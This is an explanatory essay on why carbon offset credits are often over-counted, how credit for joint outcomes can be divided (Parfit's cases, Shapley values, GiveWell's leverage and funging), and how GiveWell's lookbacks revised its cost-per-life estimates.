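Wind farms displace emissions, but most of their income comes from selling electricity, so credits rarely affect whether developers build them. Chan and Huenteler compared Chinese wind farms that received credits with others that didn't, and found no significant evidence that the credited ones were less financially viable. Probst and colleagues therefore set the wind farms' additionality to zero.

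In the cookstove trial, Aung and colleagues randomly gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 Indian households. They found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. Two-fifths of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones too, and some may have cooked larger meals. In a broader study, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the savings of 51 projects and found that about 11% of their credits were real. Projects that metered stove or fuel use had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

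Improved forest management means leaving more carbon in working forests, for example by logging less. In California's scheme, the baseline usually depends on the average carbon stock of similar forests in the region. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, by Coffield and colleagues, explains that most projects receive a large batch of credits at the start for holding more carbon than the baseline. If the regional average is 100 tonnes per hectare and an owner's forest already holds 130, the owner earns 30 credits per hectare without changing anything. Two studies covering 106 projects between them found no significant effect on carbon.

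In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley and colleagues put over-crediting in the same scheme at only 29.4%. The two results are compatible because Badgley and colleagues corrected the regional averages to match the trees on each site, but didn't examine whether owners had changed how they managed their forests.

The 16% could be too low, because Probst and colleagues count both "none detected" rows as zero, and a real effect can go undetected. It could also be too high. For avoided deforestation, they accept developers' figures for the carbon in each hectare, which were 23% to 30% higher than those in the scientific literature in a sample of 12 projects. If all such projects had the same gap, the 25% in the table would fall to about 20%. The estimate also leaves out permanence and double counting, and most of the studies don't account for leakage.

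### How a control group exposes a baseline

The first generation of forest projects, known as REDD+, usually set baselines with a reference area. The developer picked an unprotected forest that was supposed to resemble the project's, looked at how fast people had cleared it, and used a model to predict what would happen to the project's forest without protection.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Peru that was compared with a poorly matched reference area. The two areas were next to each other, but the average journey to a healthcare centre, the paper's proxy for remoteness, took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. The reference area was 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project. People were more likely to clear the reference area than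 the project area, whether or not the project existed.

For a fairer comparison, Swinfield and colleagues divided the project into squares 30 metres across. They paired each sampled square with an unprotected one elsewhere in Peru that was about as remote and had similar terrain and forest cover. Then they used satellite images to measure how much forest each group lost over the same years. The unprotected squares serve as the counterfactual, so the method doesn't require a forecast.

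An error in a baseline can produce a proportionally larger error in credits. Imagine a 10,000-hectare project that loses 20 hectares of forest a year. If the developer's baseline is a loss of 1% a year, or 100 hectares, the project appears to save 80 hectares. If matched forest elsewhere loses only 0.4%, or 40 hectares, the true saving is 20. A baseline 2.5 times the correct figure has made the claimed saving four times the true one.

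Swinfield and colleagues combined six similar evaluations, covering 44 projects. In 36 of the projects, people cleared less forest than in the controls. But together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). *Carbon credits are flawed, but they can still help save forests* (Luhn, New Scientist, May 2026) presented the result as support for both sides, since the projects protected forest but also sold far too many credits.

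Nine projects that issued especially large numbers of credits account for much of the excess. Without them, the ratio falls to about 4. The average ratio per project is also about 4, so a typical project achieved roughly a quarter of what it claimed. That average probably understates how much the group overclaimed, because it leaves out the eight projects that lost more forest than their controls, for which no ratio can be calculated. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, protected more forest than they claimed.

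Only 12 of the 42 projects with usable confidence intervals showed a statistically significant reduction, so the finding that most projects worked is weaker than it sounds. An earlier study by West and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that 68% of the credits in that study came from projects that hadn't significantly reduced deforestation. Much of the difference depends on whether one counts credits or projects, and whether a small, uncertain reduction counts as success.

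### What registries and developers say

In 2023, Verra, whose registry lists all 44 projects, called its critics' methods flawed and said it was already overhauling its own standards, according to Mongabay. Others in the industry have raised more specific objections, and researchers have since tested several of them.

One objection to these audits is that global satellite maps miss deforestation that developers' own maps detect. If the global maps miss clearing in the control areas, the audits underestimate how much forest would have been lost without the project, and so underestimate the project's benefit. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of map inside 36 projects and found the reverse: the global map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' maps showed 0.17%. With a looser definition of forest, the difference disappeared. They couldn't run the same test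 in reference areas because developers hadn't published the data.

Another objection is that outsiders don't know about local threats, such as weak land rights or a new source of pressure on the forest. If developers choose forests because they are in danger, a control group that looks similar in satellite images may be much safer, and the comparison will understate how much forest the project saved. The objection is serious because no statistical method can adjust for threats that nobody has measured.

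Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. The 23 projects they studied had claimed 3.9 times too much in total, although five had claimed too little. A hidden factor as strong as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest factor they could measure, would bring only five more projects into line with their claims. One three times as strong would still leave six projects claiming too much, and no one has identified a factor that powerful. A hidden factor could therefore justify some projects' claims, but it is unlikely to explain the over-claiming as a whole.

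The critics' estimates also differ. Probst and colleagues compared two research groups' results for the same 26 projects. One group found that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other found 18.5%, and the correlation between their project-by-project results was only 0.4. Both groups found that developers claimed far too much, but their methods don't reliably show exactly how much any single project saved.

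These studies are also not fully independent of one another. The analyses by Probst, Swinfield and Guizar-Coutiño share several authors and draw on many of the same projects. Swinfield's team recommends issuing credits by a method it helped develop. But the critics aren't all outsiders. West, who worked on several of the studies, is a former REDD+ developer and auditor.

### The reforms

Verra and Gold Standard no longer accept new wind projects in most countries, but they still issue credits from existing renewable energy projects. A newer registry, the Global Carbon Council, accepts new ones. The UN scheme that credited HFC-23 plants tightened its rules, but most of the plants had stopped issuing credits by then because demand had disappeared.

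For forests, Verra's new VM0048 method and the separate ART TREES standard replace the developer's reference area with the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state, over the previous five or six years. Independent data providers do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because it removes a major source of bias. But the baseline is still a prediction. If a state has been losing 1% of its forest a year and a new government starts enforcing the law, a project could earn credits for trees saved by that enforcement. Governments may also be more willing to join when they expect deforestation to fall.

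Swinfield and colleagues want registries to issue forest credits only after comparing each project with a control group over the same period. They note that some standards for tree planting and forest management are already adopting this approach. It would mean far fewer credits at higher prices.

Romm and colleagues doubt that reform will be enough. They conclude that many of the most popular types of offset have intractable problems, and want the market to focus on removing CO2 and storing it durably. According to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), they also think the rules for the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, which governments finalised in 2024, mostly restate principles that earlier markets ignored. That market has since issued its first credits, for activity in Myanmar. In *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026),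 the campaign group Global Forest Coalition attacks these credits over human rights abuses and poor governance.

Control groups can fix much of the baseline problem, so Romm and colleagues are too pessimistic if over-crediting is the only concern. But a control group can't guarantee that a forest will stand for centuries, and it can miss leakage. If loggers move from the project into the forest that serves as its control, the project will look more effective than it is. The case for protecting forests is therefore stronger than the case for using them to offset emissions from a flight.

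### Is the flight neutral?

Suppose a traveller's share of a flight's emissions is one tonne, and they buy one credit. If the credit is typical of the 972 million that Probst and colleagues analysed, it represents about 0.16 tonnes of real reductions, which leaves 0.84. A forest credit with the average result for its type leaves 0.75 tonnes, and an HFC-23 credit leaves 0.32. A credit from a Chinese wind farm probably leaves the whole tonne. In none of these cases is the flight neutral. (The country that hosts the project may also count the same reduction towards its own target, which is a separate problem.)

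The 16% figure is an average, so it would be wrong to tell the traveller that their credit has a 16% chance of being real. Suppose 100 projects each issue one credit, and they save an average of 0.16 tonnes per credit. If 16 projects save a full tonne and the rest save nothing, a randomly chosen credit does have a 16% chance of being real. But if every project saves 0.16 tonnes, every credit is partly real. Among the actual projects, some achieve nothing, many achieve part of what they claimed and a few achieve more.

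The overall average also gives more weight to projects that issued more credits. If one project issues 900 credits and saves nothing, while another issues 100 and saves 50 tonnes, 5% of the credits are real, but the average project achieves 25% of its claim. The forest projects show the same pattern. About one-eleventh of their claimed savings were real overall, but a typical project achieved about a quarter of its claim.

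The traveller can usually find out what type of project a credit comes from, which is more informative than the overall average for past credits. The 16% figure covers six types of project under mostly older rules, so it isn't an estimate for landfill gas, which Romm and colleagues consider one of the more promising types, or for forest credits under the new standards.

Average and marginal impact also differ. A registry issues a credit after the emissions cut it represents has supposedly happened, so buying the credit can't cause that cut, just as buying a chicken can't cause that chicken's death. The purchase can only encourage developers to do more in future. It may achieve much less than 0.16 tonnes if the credit comes from a large unsold stock, though it could achieve more if it helps a good project expand. The audits measure what past projects saved, and they don't show how developers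 respond to one more sale.

At 0.16 tonnes per credit, the traveller would need a little over six credits to make up one tonne. But credits from a wind farm that would have existed anyway save nothing, however many the traveller buys. Swinfield and colleagues suggest buying from several projects, which reduces the risk of choosing one bad one but doesn't help if all of them use baselines that err in the same direction.

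Real reductions can still be fairly cheap. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) puts the price of a REDD+ credit at $5 to $15. Even if only one credit in 10.7 is real, a real reduction costs about $50 to $160 per tonne, before adjusting for leakage or permanence. Climeworks, a company that captures CO2 from the air and stores it underground, charges $500 or more. Madhavapeddy, a co-author of the Swinfield paper, thinks forest credits should cost more and that buyers should almost never use them to cancel out emissions. The University of Cambridge, where he works, calls such payments "carbon contributions" rather than offsets.

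Without the claim that the credit makes the flight carbon neutral, the traveller can compare the options directly. If they would have flown anyway, buying the credit saves 0.16 tonnes. But if they fly only because the offset is available, emissions are 0.84 tonnes higher than if they had stayed at home.

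## Dividing the credit without counting it twice

Suppose the traveller's credit is sound, and a forest project in Peru kept an extra tonne of CO2 out of the air. The traveller subtracts that tonne from the flight's emissions. Peru's government also counts it towards its climate target, because the project lowered the country's total emissions by a tonne. Together they claim two tonnes, but the project saved only one.

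"Double counting" also refers to a different problem, which can arise even when nobody keeps accounts. If the project needed both a donor's money and a village's consent, the donor and the villagers can each truthfully say that the saving depended on them. Adding their claims together again gives two tonnes when only one was saved. Bookkeeping rules can stop Peru and the traveller from claiming the same tonne, but they can't determine how much the donor achieved.

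### One tonne in two ledgers

Countries that trade credits under the Paris Agreement use a rule called a corresponding adjustment. Suppose two countries would each emit 100 million tonnes. A project cuts the first country's emissions to 90 million, and the second country buys the 10 million credits. Without an adjustment, both report 90 million, for a total of 180 million, although together they emitted 190 million. The adjustment makes the seller add back the 10 million tonnes it sold and report 100 million, while the buyer still reports 90 million, so the total is 190 million.

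The adjustment can also change real emissions. Suppose the seller has promised to cut its emissions to 90 million tonnes. If it can count the reductions it sold, it has already met its target, but if it has to add them back, it must cut another 10 million tonnes. The adjustment forces no extra cuts, though, if the target is so lax that the seller would meet it either way. And a credit for a forest that nobody was going to clear still doesn't reduce emissions.

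Governments have to make this adjustment when they approve credits for use towards another country's target. Credits for private buyers often come without one. The traveller's personal tally isn't part of any national total, so the countries' accounts still add up, but Peru may cut a tonne less elsewhere because the forest has helped it reach its target.

Supply chains produce the same overlap on purpose. When a power plant burns coal to run a steelworks that supplies a carmaker, all three companies can include the same tonne in their footprints, because each of them could do something about it. None of the three footprints is wrong. Anyone who wants the total should add up only direct emissions, which here means the power plant's. And if the plant switches to a cleaner fuel, all three companies may announce the reduction, but it happened once. (Clean-energy certificates avoid this by letting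 only one buyer retire each certificate.)

### Parfit's two rescues

No rule for tallying credit helps when several people's actions were all necessary. One option is to give everyone an equal part of the result. Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view and argued against it with two cases, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*.

In the earlier example, the First Rescue Mission, five people go to save 100 when four would be enough. In Parfit's version, the 100 are miners in a flooding shaft, and the rescuers' weight raises the lift. Your share as one of the five would be 20 lives, but the other four can save all the miners without you, so you should save ten people elsewhere.

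In the Second Rescue Mission, you and three others are the only people who can rescue a group of 100, and all 100 will die if any of you stays away. You could instead save 50 other people on your own. On the share-of-the-total view, your share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so you should save the 50, even though the 100 will then die.

Chappell (2021) says in *Parfit's Ethics* that what matters is the total under each option. The totals are 110 lives against 100 in the first case and 100 against 50 in the second, and dividing them by the size of the group adds nothing.

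*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) describes an odder result of dividing credit. If you pay someone $100 to deliver life-saving medicine, you share the credit with them, but if you pay a robot, you keep it all, so the robot delivery counts as twice as good. The post replies to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves "all the credit" for saving a boy from malaria when his mother chose to use the bed net. A reader comments that Wenar was asking how to assign credit, not how to decide. The reader has a point, because Parfit's cases show that shares are a bad guide to choosing, but not that the mother deserves no credit.

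Parfit also recognised a weakness in marginal impact. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit looked at the acts as a set and held that both shooters act wrongly, because they belong to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently.

Chappell applies the same idea to two surgeons who can only save patients together. If both catch the first train they save ten people, if both catch the second they save two, and if they separate they save nobody. Once both have settled on the second train, neither can save more people by switching alone, so each one's choice looks right even though together they save eight fewer people than they could have.

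### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result in a way that allows for such overlaps. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (result once the person has joined − result just before)

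Say a project needs gifts from all three of its donors to save three lives. Whoever gives third adds three lives, and the other two add none. Each donor comes third in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6 × 3 = 1 life.

Now suppose any two gifts would have been enough, but all three donors gave. The second gift to arrive adds three lives, and the first and third add none. Each donor comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each is again credited with one life.

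| Project | Marginal impact of each donor | Sum | Shapley value of each donor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all three gifts | 3 lives | 9 | 1 life | 3 |
| Needs any two gifts | 0 lives | 0 | 1 life | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to the three lives saved in each project, while the marginal impacts add up to nine in one and zero in the other. But a donor who is thinking of pulling out needs to know whether three fewer people would be saved or the same number, and they can't tell from their Shapley value, which is one life in both projects.

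### The case for deciding by shares

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) is the best-known case for them within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. (Its members usually call marginal impact "counterfactual impact".) Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each had a marginal impact of zero, and rescaling zeros can't give either of them credit. Their Shapley values give them half the credit each. Similarly, if ten people each publish something dangerous and the first publication does all the damage, the damage would have happened without any one of them, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm.

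Sempere also thinks people would make better decisions by maximising Shapley values. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each has a marginal impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If they fund Q and R instead, each has a marginal impact of 10, but together they produce 20 units rather than 15. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to choose Q and R.

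Another worry is that donors will wait for each other to pay. Alice might wait until Bob has paid, then finish the project and credit herself with all 15 units. If they deal with each other year after year, Bob will learn to wait too. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation.

The mathematical argument for the Shapley value is that no other formula satisfies all four of these rules: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, the shares from two separate projects can be added together, and somebody who never adds anything gets nothing. Splitting everything equally satisfies the first three rules but gives a share to somebody who adds nothing, so the last rule can't be derived from the others, although Sempere suggests it can. These are rules for dividing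 a result fairly, and it doesn't follow that anyone should choose actions by them.

### Where shares go wrong

Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P, which produces 15 units, or fund Q, which produces 10. Her half of the credit for P is only 7.5 units, so if she chooses by her share of the credit, she funds Q, and the result is five units worse. If she instead treats Bob's payment as part of the background, she is the only participant left, and her Shapley value equals her marginal impact.

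A more careful calculation includes what people could achieve alone. In the Second Rescue Mission, you come last in a quarter of the orders and add 100 lives. In the rest, you add the 50 you could save by yourself. The average is (100 + 3 × 50) / 4 = 62.5, which is more than the 50 you would be credited with for going elsewhere, so you correctly join. But once the calculation includes all the alternatives, your choice changes only one number in it, the total that everyone achieves. The Shapley value then takes more arithmetic than marginal impact but ranks your options in exactly the same way.

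What about Alice and Bob before either has paid? *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* considers a similar objection, in which all four rescuers could save 50 people alone, or 200 in total. If one person's refusal would lead the others to go off and save 50 each, refusing saves 200 lives instead of 100, and marginal impact already favours it. Joining is best only if the other three will join regardless, and then it really is best, since it saves 100 people instead of 50. (The post has 200 instead of 100 at this point, which looks like a slip.)

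That answer works for one rescuer but is less help to four who can't talk to each other. If each correctly expects the others to join, each should join, and together they save 100 people when they could have saved 200. They need a chance to compare whole plans before anyone commits. Shapley values can point them to the better plan, but so can comparing how many people each plan saves.

Shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million vaccinating 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that raises the rate to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the state is really ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though the reminders have the same effect.

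Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, discuss benefits that arrive in lumps, such as the end of an oppressive custom. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A donor who judged campaigns by the results of the last dollar would have seen no benefit until shortly before the custom ended. They think the Shapley value handles such cases in principle but is hard to use in practice, because it requires knowing what every possible combination of participants would have achieved. Twenty participants can form more than a million combinations, and donors rarely know the results of even a few.

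### When a gift moves other people's money

Marginal impact is hard to estimate too, because other funders respond to a gift. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses the term "leverage" when a gift draws in other funders' money and "funging" (from "fungible") when a gift displaces it.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that buys $5,000 worth of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Otherwise, the government would have spent its money on something that saved 250. GiveWell has used three methods to work out the cost of saving a life:

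| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everybody's spending | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half the government's spending | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count the charity's spending and subtract what the government gave up | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

GiveWell adopted the last method in 2017 because it best reflects what the charity changes. The government could do the same calculation and claim the same 750 lives, so their claims would total 1,500. Shapley values would give the charity 375 and the government 625. A donor deciding whether to buy the pills should still use 750, as long as the government will respond that way.

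Displacement has the opposite effect on the total. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, and Britain's aid department, which would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets, spends that money on something half as valuable. AMF's marginal impact is worth $750,000 of nets and the department's is worth $250,000. These impacts add up to $1 million, but the two organizations produced $1.25 million of value.

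These responses can matter more than the price of the treatment. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares malaria medicine for children in the Nigerian state of Sokoto and in Togo. It puts the chance that another big malaria funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto and 65% in Togo. GiveWell values that funder's alternative spending at about 14% of the value of spending on the medicine. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.86, or 17% of the benefit, in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. This difference accounts for a large part of the gap in GiveWell's final ratings, which put the medicine at about 30 times the cost-effectiveness of giving people cash in Sokoto's case and 11 times in Togo's.

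A reader asked whether the probabilities came "out of a hat", and a GiveWell researcher agreed that they were subjective guesses. GiveWell has sometimes checked whether other funders paid for programmes it turned down. Looking back on a recent year, one of its staff still described a substantial risk of either missing urgent funding gaps or filling ones that another funder would have filled.

Small donors can cause funging without realising it. GiveWell (2021) imagines that it has $15 million to allocate, and that its best option is a $5 million vitamin A programme, followed by $20 million of bed nets. If somebody donates $50 to the vitamin programme, GiveWell gives it $50 less and spends the difference on nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets.

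*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) describes a $276 million grant for AMF to distribute 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark. Donations to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund supplied $57.9 million of that, which left GiveWell and its co-funder with more of their own money for other grants. Lewars, who manages a fund himself, estimates that those other grants average about 6 times the benchmark. If GiveWell would have funded the nets in full anyway, each donated dollar achieved about 6 times the benchmark rather than 16.

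### Seventy thousand tonnes each

Masley compares three people who want to help the climate. Kate spends a year on a committee of 500 that keeps a nuclear plant open for another ten years. Bob goes vegan for a year. Freddy gives up sending ChatGPT 2,000 prompts a day. Masley says Kate prevented 70,000 tonnes of CO2, Bob 0.4 and Freddy 0.2.

He gives no calculation for Kate, but 500 × 70,000 is 35 million tonnes. Gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would produce almost exactly that if they replaced a one-gigawatt reactor running nonstop for ten years. So the total is possible, but it assumes that wind and solar would have replaced none of the lost power, and that the plant would have closed without the campaign.

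On the share-of-the-total view, Kate's credit is 35 million tonnes divided by 500 members, or 70,000 tonnes. But she prevented nothing if the other 499 would have won anyway, and all 35 million tonnes if the campaign needed every member. Even as a share of the credit, 70,000 tonnes is too high if the campaign also needed a regulator or the plant's owner to agree. Dividing equally would also give a 501st member who only attended meetings a share of about 69,900 tonnes.

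Someone who is thinking of joining needs a different estimate:

expected impact = increase in the chance of success × emissions avoided if the campaign succeeds

Suppose gas would have supplied only 40% of the replacement power, so success avoids 14 million tonnes. Suppose also that the committee as a whole raises the chance of success by ten percentage points and its members contribute equally. Each member then has an expected impact of 0.1 × 14 million / 500 = 2,800 tonnes, which is a twenty-fifth of Masley's figure but still 7,000 times Bob's.

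Masley's ranking therefore still holds, although his number is wrong. Kate would only have to raise the campaign's chance of success by more than one in 35 million to beat Bob. She should find out whether the campaign has a realistic chance and whether it lacks something she can provide. A lawyer who joins a committee with no lawyers may add far more than 2,800 tonnes, while the fortieth volunteer for a job that needs ten may add almost nothing. A year of campaigning may also be a much greater sacrifice for her than a year of vegan meals is for Bob.

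### Seven dollars for every dollar

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that the organization spent $2.3 million that year and produced $16 million in value for such charities, a "giving multiplier" of 7.

*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) credits the organisation with only part of what its members give. An average pledger donates about $100,000 over a lifetime, but the evaluation counts only $15,000 of that after discounting for gifts that would have happened anyway, gifts to less effective charities and gifts far in the future. The evidence on what would have happened anyway comes largely from surveys. One went to nine of the largest donors who hadn't pledged. Five replied, and only one said the organisation had increased their giving that year, by about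 $4,000. The evaluation therefore leaves out all donors without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more.

Overlap with other organisations is harder to handle. If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Whitfield counts the whole gift for Giving What We Can. He says the aim is to be useful rather than to attribute credit "correctly", because the full value of the gift should count as a reason for the organisation to work with that donor. Giving What We Can does divide the credit with partners who help it recruit pledgers. Whoever brings in a new pledge counts $10,000, and Giving What We Can counts the other $5,000 for looking after the pledger.

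If a second organisation had been necessary for all of the $16 million and took half the credit, the multiplier would be 3.5. If it had been necessary for half the money, the multiplier would be 5.2. Counting the donors as a third party to every gift would lower the 3.5 to 2.3. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the true overlap, but they show why adding up the multipliers of several fundraising groups could give a total larger than all the money donated.

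None of these figures is the right one for someone deciding whether to give Giving What We Can another $1,000. The donor needs to know what the next dollar will raise, and the 7 is an average over past spending, as the evaluation warns. Whitfield expects the next dollar to raise less than the average, because the easiest opportunities come first. An outside evaluation, *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, put the marginal figure for 2025 at about 13. The average has also changed a lot, from 30 in 2020–2022 to 6 in 2023–2024, and Whitfield's most pessimistic assumptions for the later period give 0.9. In comments on Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield agrees that results from the organization's increased spending should help estimate the marginal multiplier, though they may take more than a year to appear.

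The donor also needs to ask where the extra donations come from. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points out that if $10 of fundraising brings a charity $20, the $20 may displace another funder's grant or a gift to a different charity. If the money would have gone to an equally good charity anyway, the fundraising achieved nothing.

### Choosing the right figure

Someone deciding whether to donate, join or withdraw should use marginal impact, based on the best available guess about how others will respond. This holds even if other people could truthfully claim the same result. If a donor's $5,000 paid for bed nets and saved a child, the donor can say that the child would have died without the money, and the people who delivered the net can say the same about their work.

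Parties that can still plan together should compare the total costs and benefits of each joint plan. Imagine two fundraising groups that are both necessary to win a $10 donation. Each would spend $6, because each counts the full $10 as its own impact. Together they would spend $12 to raise $10. If they compared their joint costs with the joint result, or credited themselves with $5 each, they would not pursue the donation. But if one group has already spent its $6, the other should go ahead, because its $6 will now bring in $10.

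Shares are the right choice when people will add the figures up, for example to report what a whole movement achieved, or when they want to divide a prize or a bill. Shapley values are one reasonable way to calculate shares, and an equal split will often do when nobody knows enough to calculate them. An assistant that tells Kate her share of the campaign was 70,000 tonnes should also tell her what it assumed about the campaign's success and who else deserves credit. If she asks whether to join the next campaign, it should instead estimate what that campaign would lose without her.

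## How charity estimates changed when they were checked

A donor's marginal impact often depends on the cost of saving a life. Evaluators have to estimate that cost because nobody knows which children would have died without the charity. GiveWell has done this for years, and in 2025 it began publishing reviews of its old grants, which it calls lookbacks, to check how accurate its estimates had been.

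### How to build a cost per life saved

GiveWell (2017) gives an example of a calculation that is too simple. If 100 bed nets cost $10 each, last five years and save one child a year, then saving a life costs $200. But this calculation counts every net delivered, and a net only protects a child who sleeps under it. It also ignores that some children would have had a net anyway.

GiveWell's own models have more links. GiveWell's *New Incentives — Nigeria Expansion and Extension* gives figures for New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring infants for routine vaccinations. For each $100,000 spent in the state of Bauchi:

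deaths averted = infants vaccinated × share who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated × risk of death if unvaccinated × share of those deaths that vaccines prevent

= 4,236 × 0.36 × 0.037 × 0.76 = 43

That is about $2,300 per death averted.

The number of infants depends on the charity's costs. The 36% is calculated from a randomised trial and local vaccination rates. In the trial, the payments raised vaccination rates by 22 percentage points. If 39% of infants in Bauchi would get their vaccines anyway, the payments bring the rate to 61%, so 22 of every 61 vaccinated infants are vaccinated because of the programme. The trial took place in three other states, so GiveWell has to assume that the result applies in Bauchi. The risk of death comes from a model of local disease rates, not from a count of deaths.

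GiveWell then adjusts the total for deaths prevented after age five, for fraud, and for how other funders respond. To compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, it expresses each result as a multiple of the good the same money would do if given as cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveWell (2023) set its funding threshold at 10 times cash.

Because the links are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the final figure by the same proportion, and two errors in opposite directions can offset each other and go unnoticed.

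### The price that halved

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives covers a grant of $16.8 million for 2021 to 2023.

| Input | Estimate in 2020 | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child enrolled | $38 | $18 |
| Share who would have had the vaccines anyway | 67% | 76% |
| Risk that an unvaccinated child dies before five from these diseases | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of those deaths that vaccines prevent | 57% | 55% |
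| Deaths averted, after adjustments | 4,297 | 7,937 |
| Cost per death averted | $3,910 | $2,117 |

The largest error was in the cost of enrolling each child. GiveWell had expected the money to enrol about 440,000 children, and now thinks it enrolled about 910,000. It attributes the difference to economies of scale, savings by the charity and the falling value of Nigeria's currency, but hasn't worked out how much each contributed. The breakdown matters for future grants because the currency could recover, which would raise the cost per child.

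Two other links moved in opposite directions. The share of enrolled children who would otherwise have missed their vaccines fell from 33% to 24%, which by itself would cut the deaths averted by about a quarter. The higher risk of death raised them by about a quarter. Part of that increase comes from an assumption about how many deaths vaccines prevent indirectly, by making children healthier in general. GiveWell used to assume 0.5 such deaths for every death prevented directly. It now assumes 0.75, which raises the risk figure by a sixth, though it says it is highly uncertain about these effects.

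GiveWell had also attached probabilities to 21 predictions about New Incentives, such as whether clinics would run out of vaccines, and it judged eight of them accurate. A standard score for such predictions is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). GiveWell scored 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. This is a small test, since several of the questions were about the same thing in different periods.

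The review itself contained mistakes. GiveWell published the first version on July 9, 2025, with the headline that its full $120 million in grants to New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Later that month, it discovered that it had calculated the cost per death averted from the costs it projected when it made the grants, rather than from what New Incentives actually spent. Using actual costs raises the estimate to about 45,000 deaths. GiveWell also decided that the headline was misleading because New Incentives hadn't yet spent all the money, so it switched the headline to the smaller grant in the table.

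An outside critic prompted GiveWell to recheck its estimate by arguing that it seemed too optimistic. The error GiveWell found was unrelated to the critic's objection, and fixing it raised the estimate. The figures 27,000 and 7,900 cover different amounts of money, but an assistant that finds them on separate pages might wrongly report that the estimate collapsed.

### Fewer children to help

Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give young children vitamin A capsules, because a lack of the vitamin makes infections more dangerous. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* estimates that the first two years of a $7.5 million grant for five Nigerian states averted about 450 deaths. GiveWell's original assumptions would have given 2,200. (An earlier version of the full review gave 2,000, apparently because it used planned spending of $5 million instead of the actual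 $5.5 million.)

This time delivery went to plan, and about 11 million vitamin A capsules were given out. But GiveWell had been wrong about how many children lacked vitamin A and how many would have received capsules anyway.

GiveWell had assumed that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A. It lowered this to 14% after a new national survey, although the survey used two tests that gave very different results. According to GiveWell, the lower deficiency rate and a smaller change in the estimated burden of measles and diarrhoea cut the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness in the five states by about 60%. GiveWell also raised its estimate of the share of children who would have received capsules without Helen Keller from 5% to about 45%, which cut estimated cost-effectiveness by roughly another 40%. Together, these changes leave 24% of the original figure (0.4 × 0.6), or about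 530 deaths. Smaller changes account for most of the remaining gap.

The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell had used everywhere Helen Keller worked. A survey before the first campaign could have replaced it, and GiveWell says it missed the chance to run one in at least three of the states.

The deficiency rate matters so much because the vitamin A trials took place under different conditions from those in the places GiveWell models. In the trials, vitamin A lowered young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in those places. Even if the trials were flawless, an assistant that multiplied their result by the number of children reached would get a figure that was far too high.

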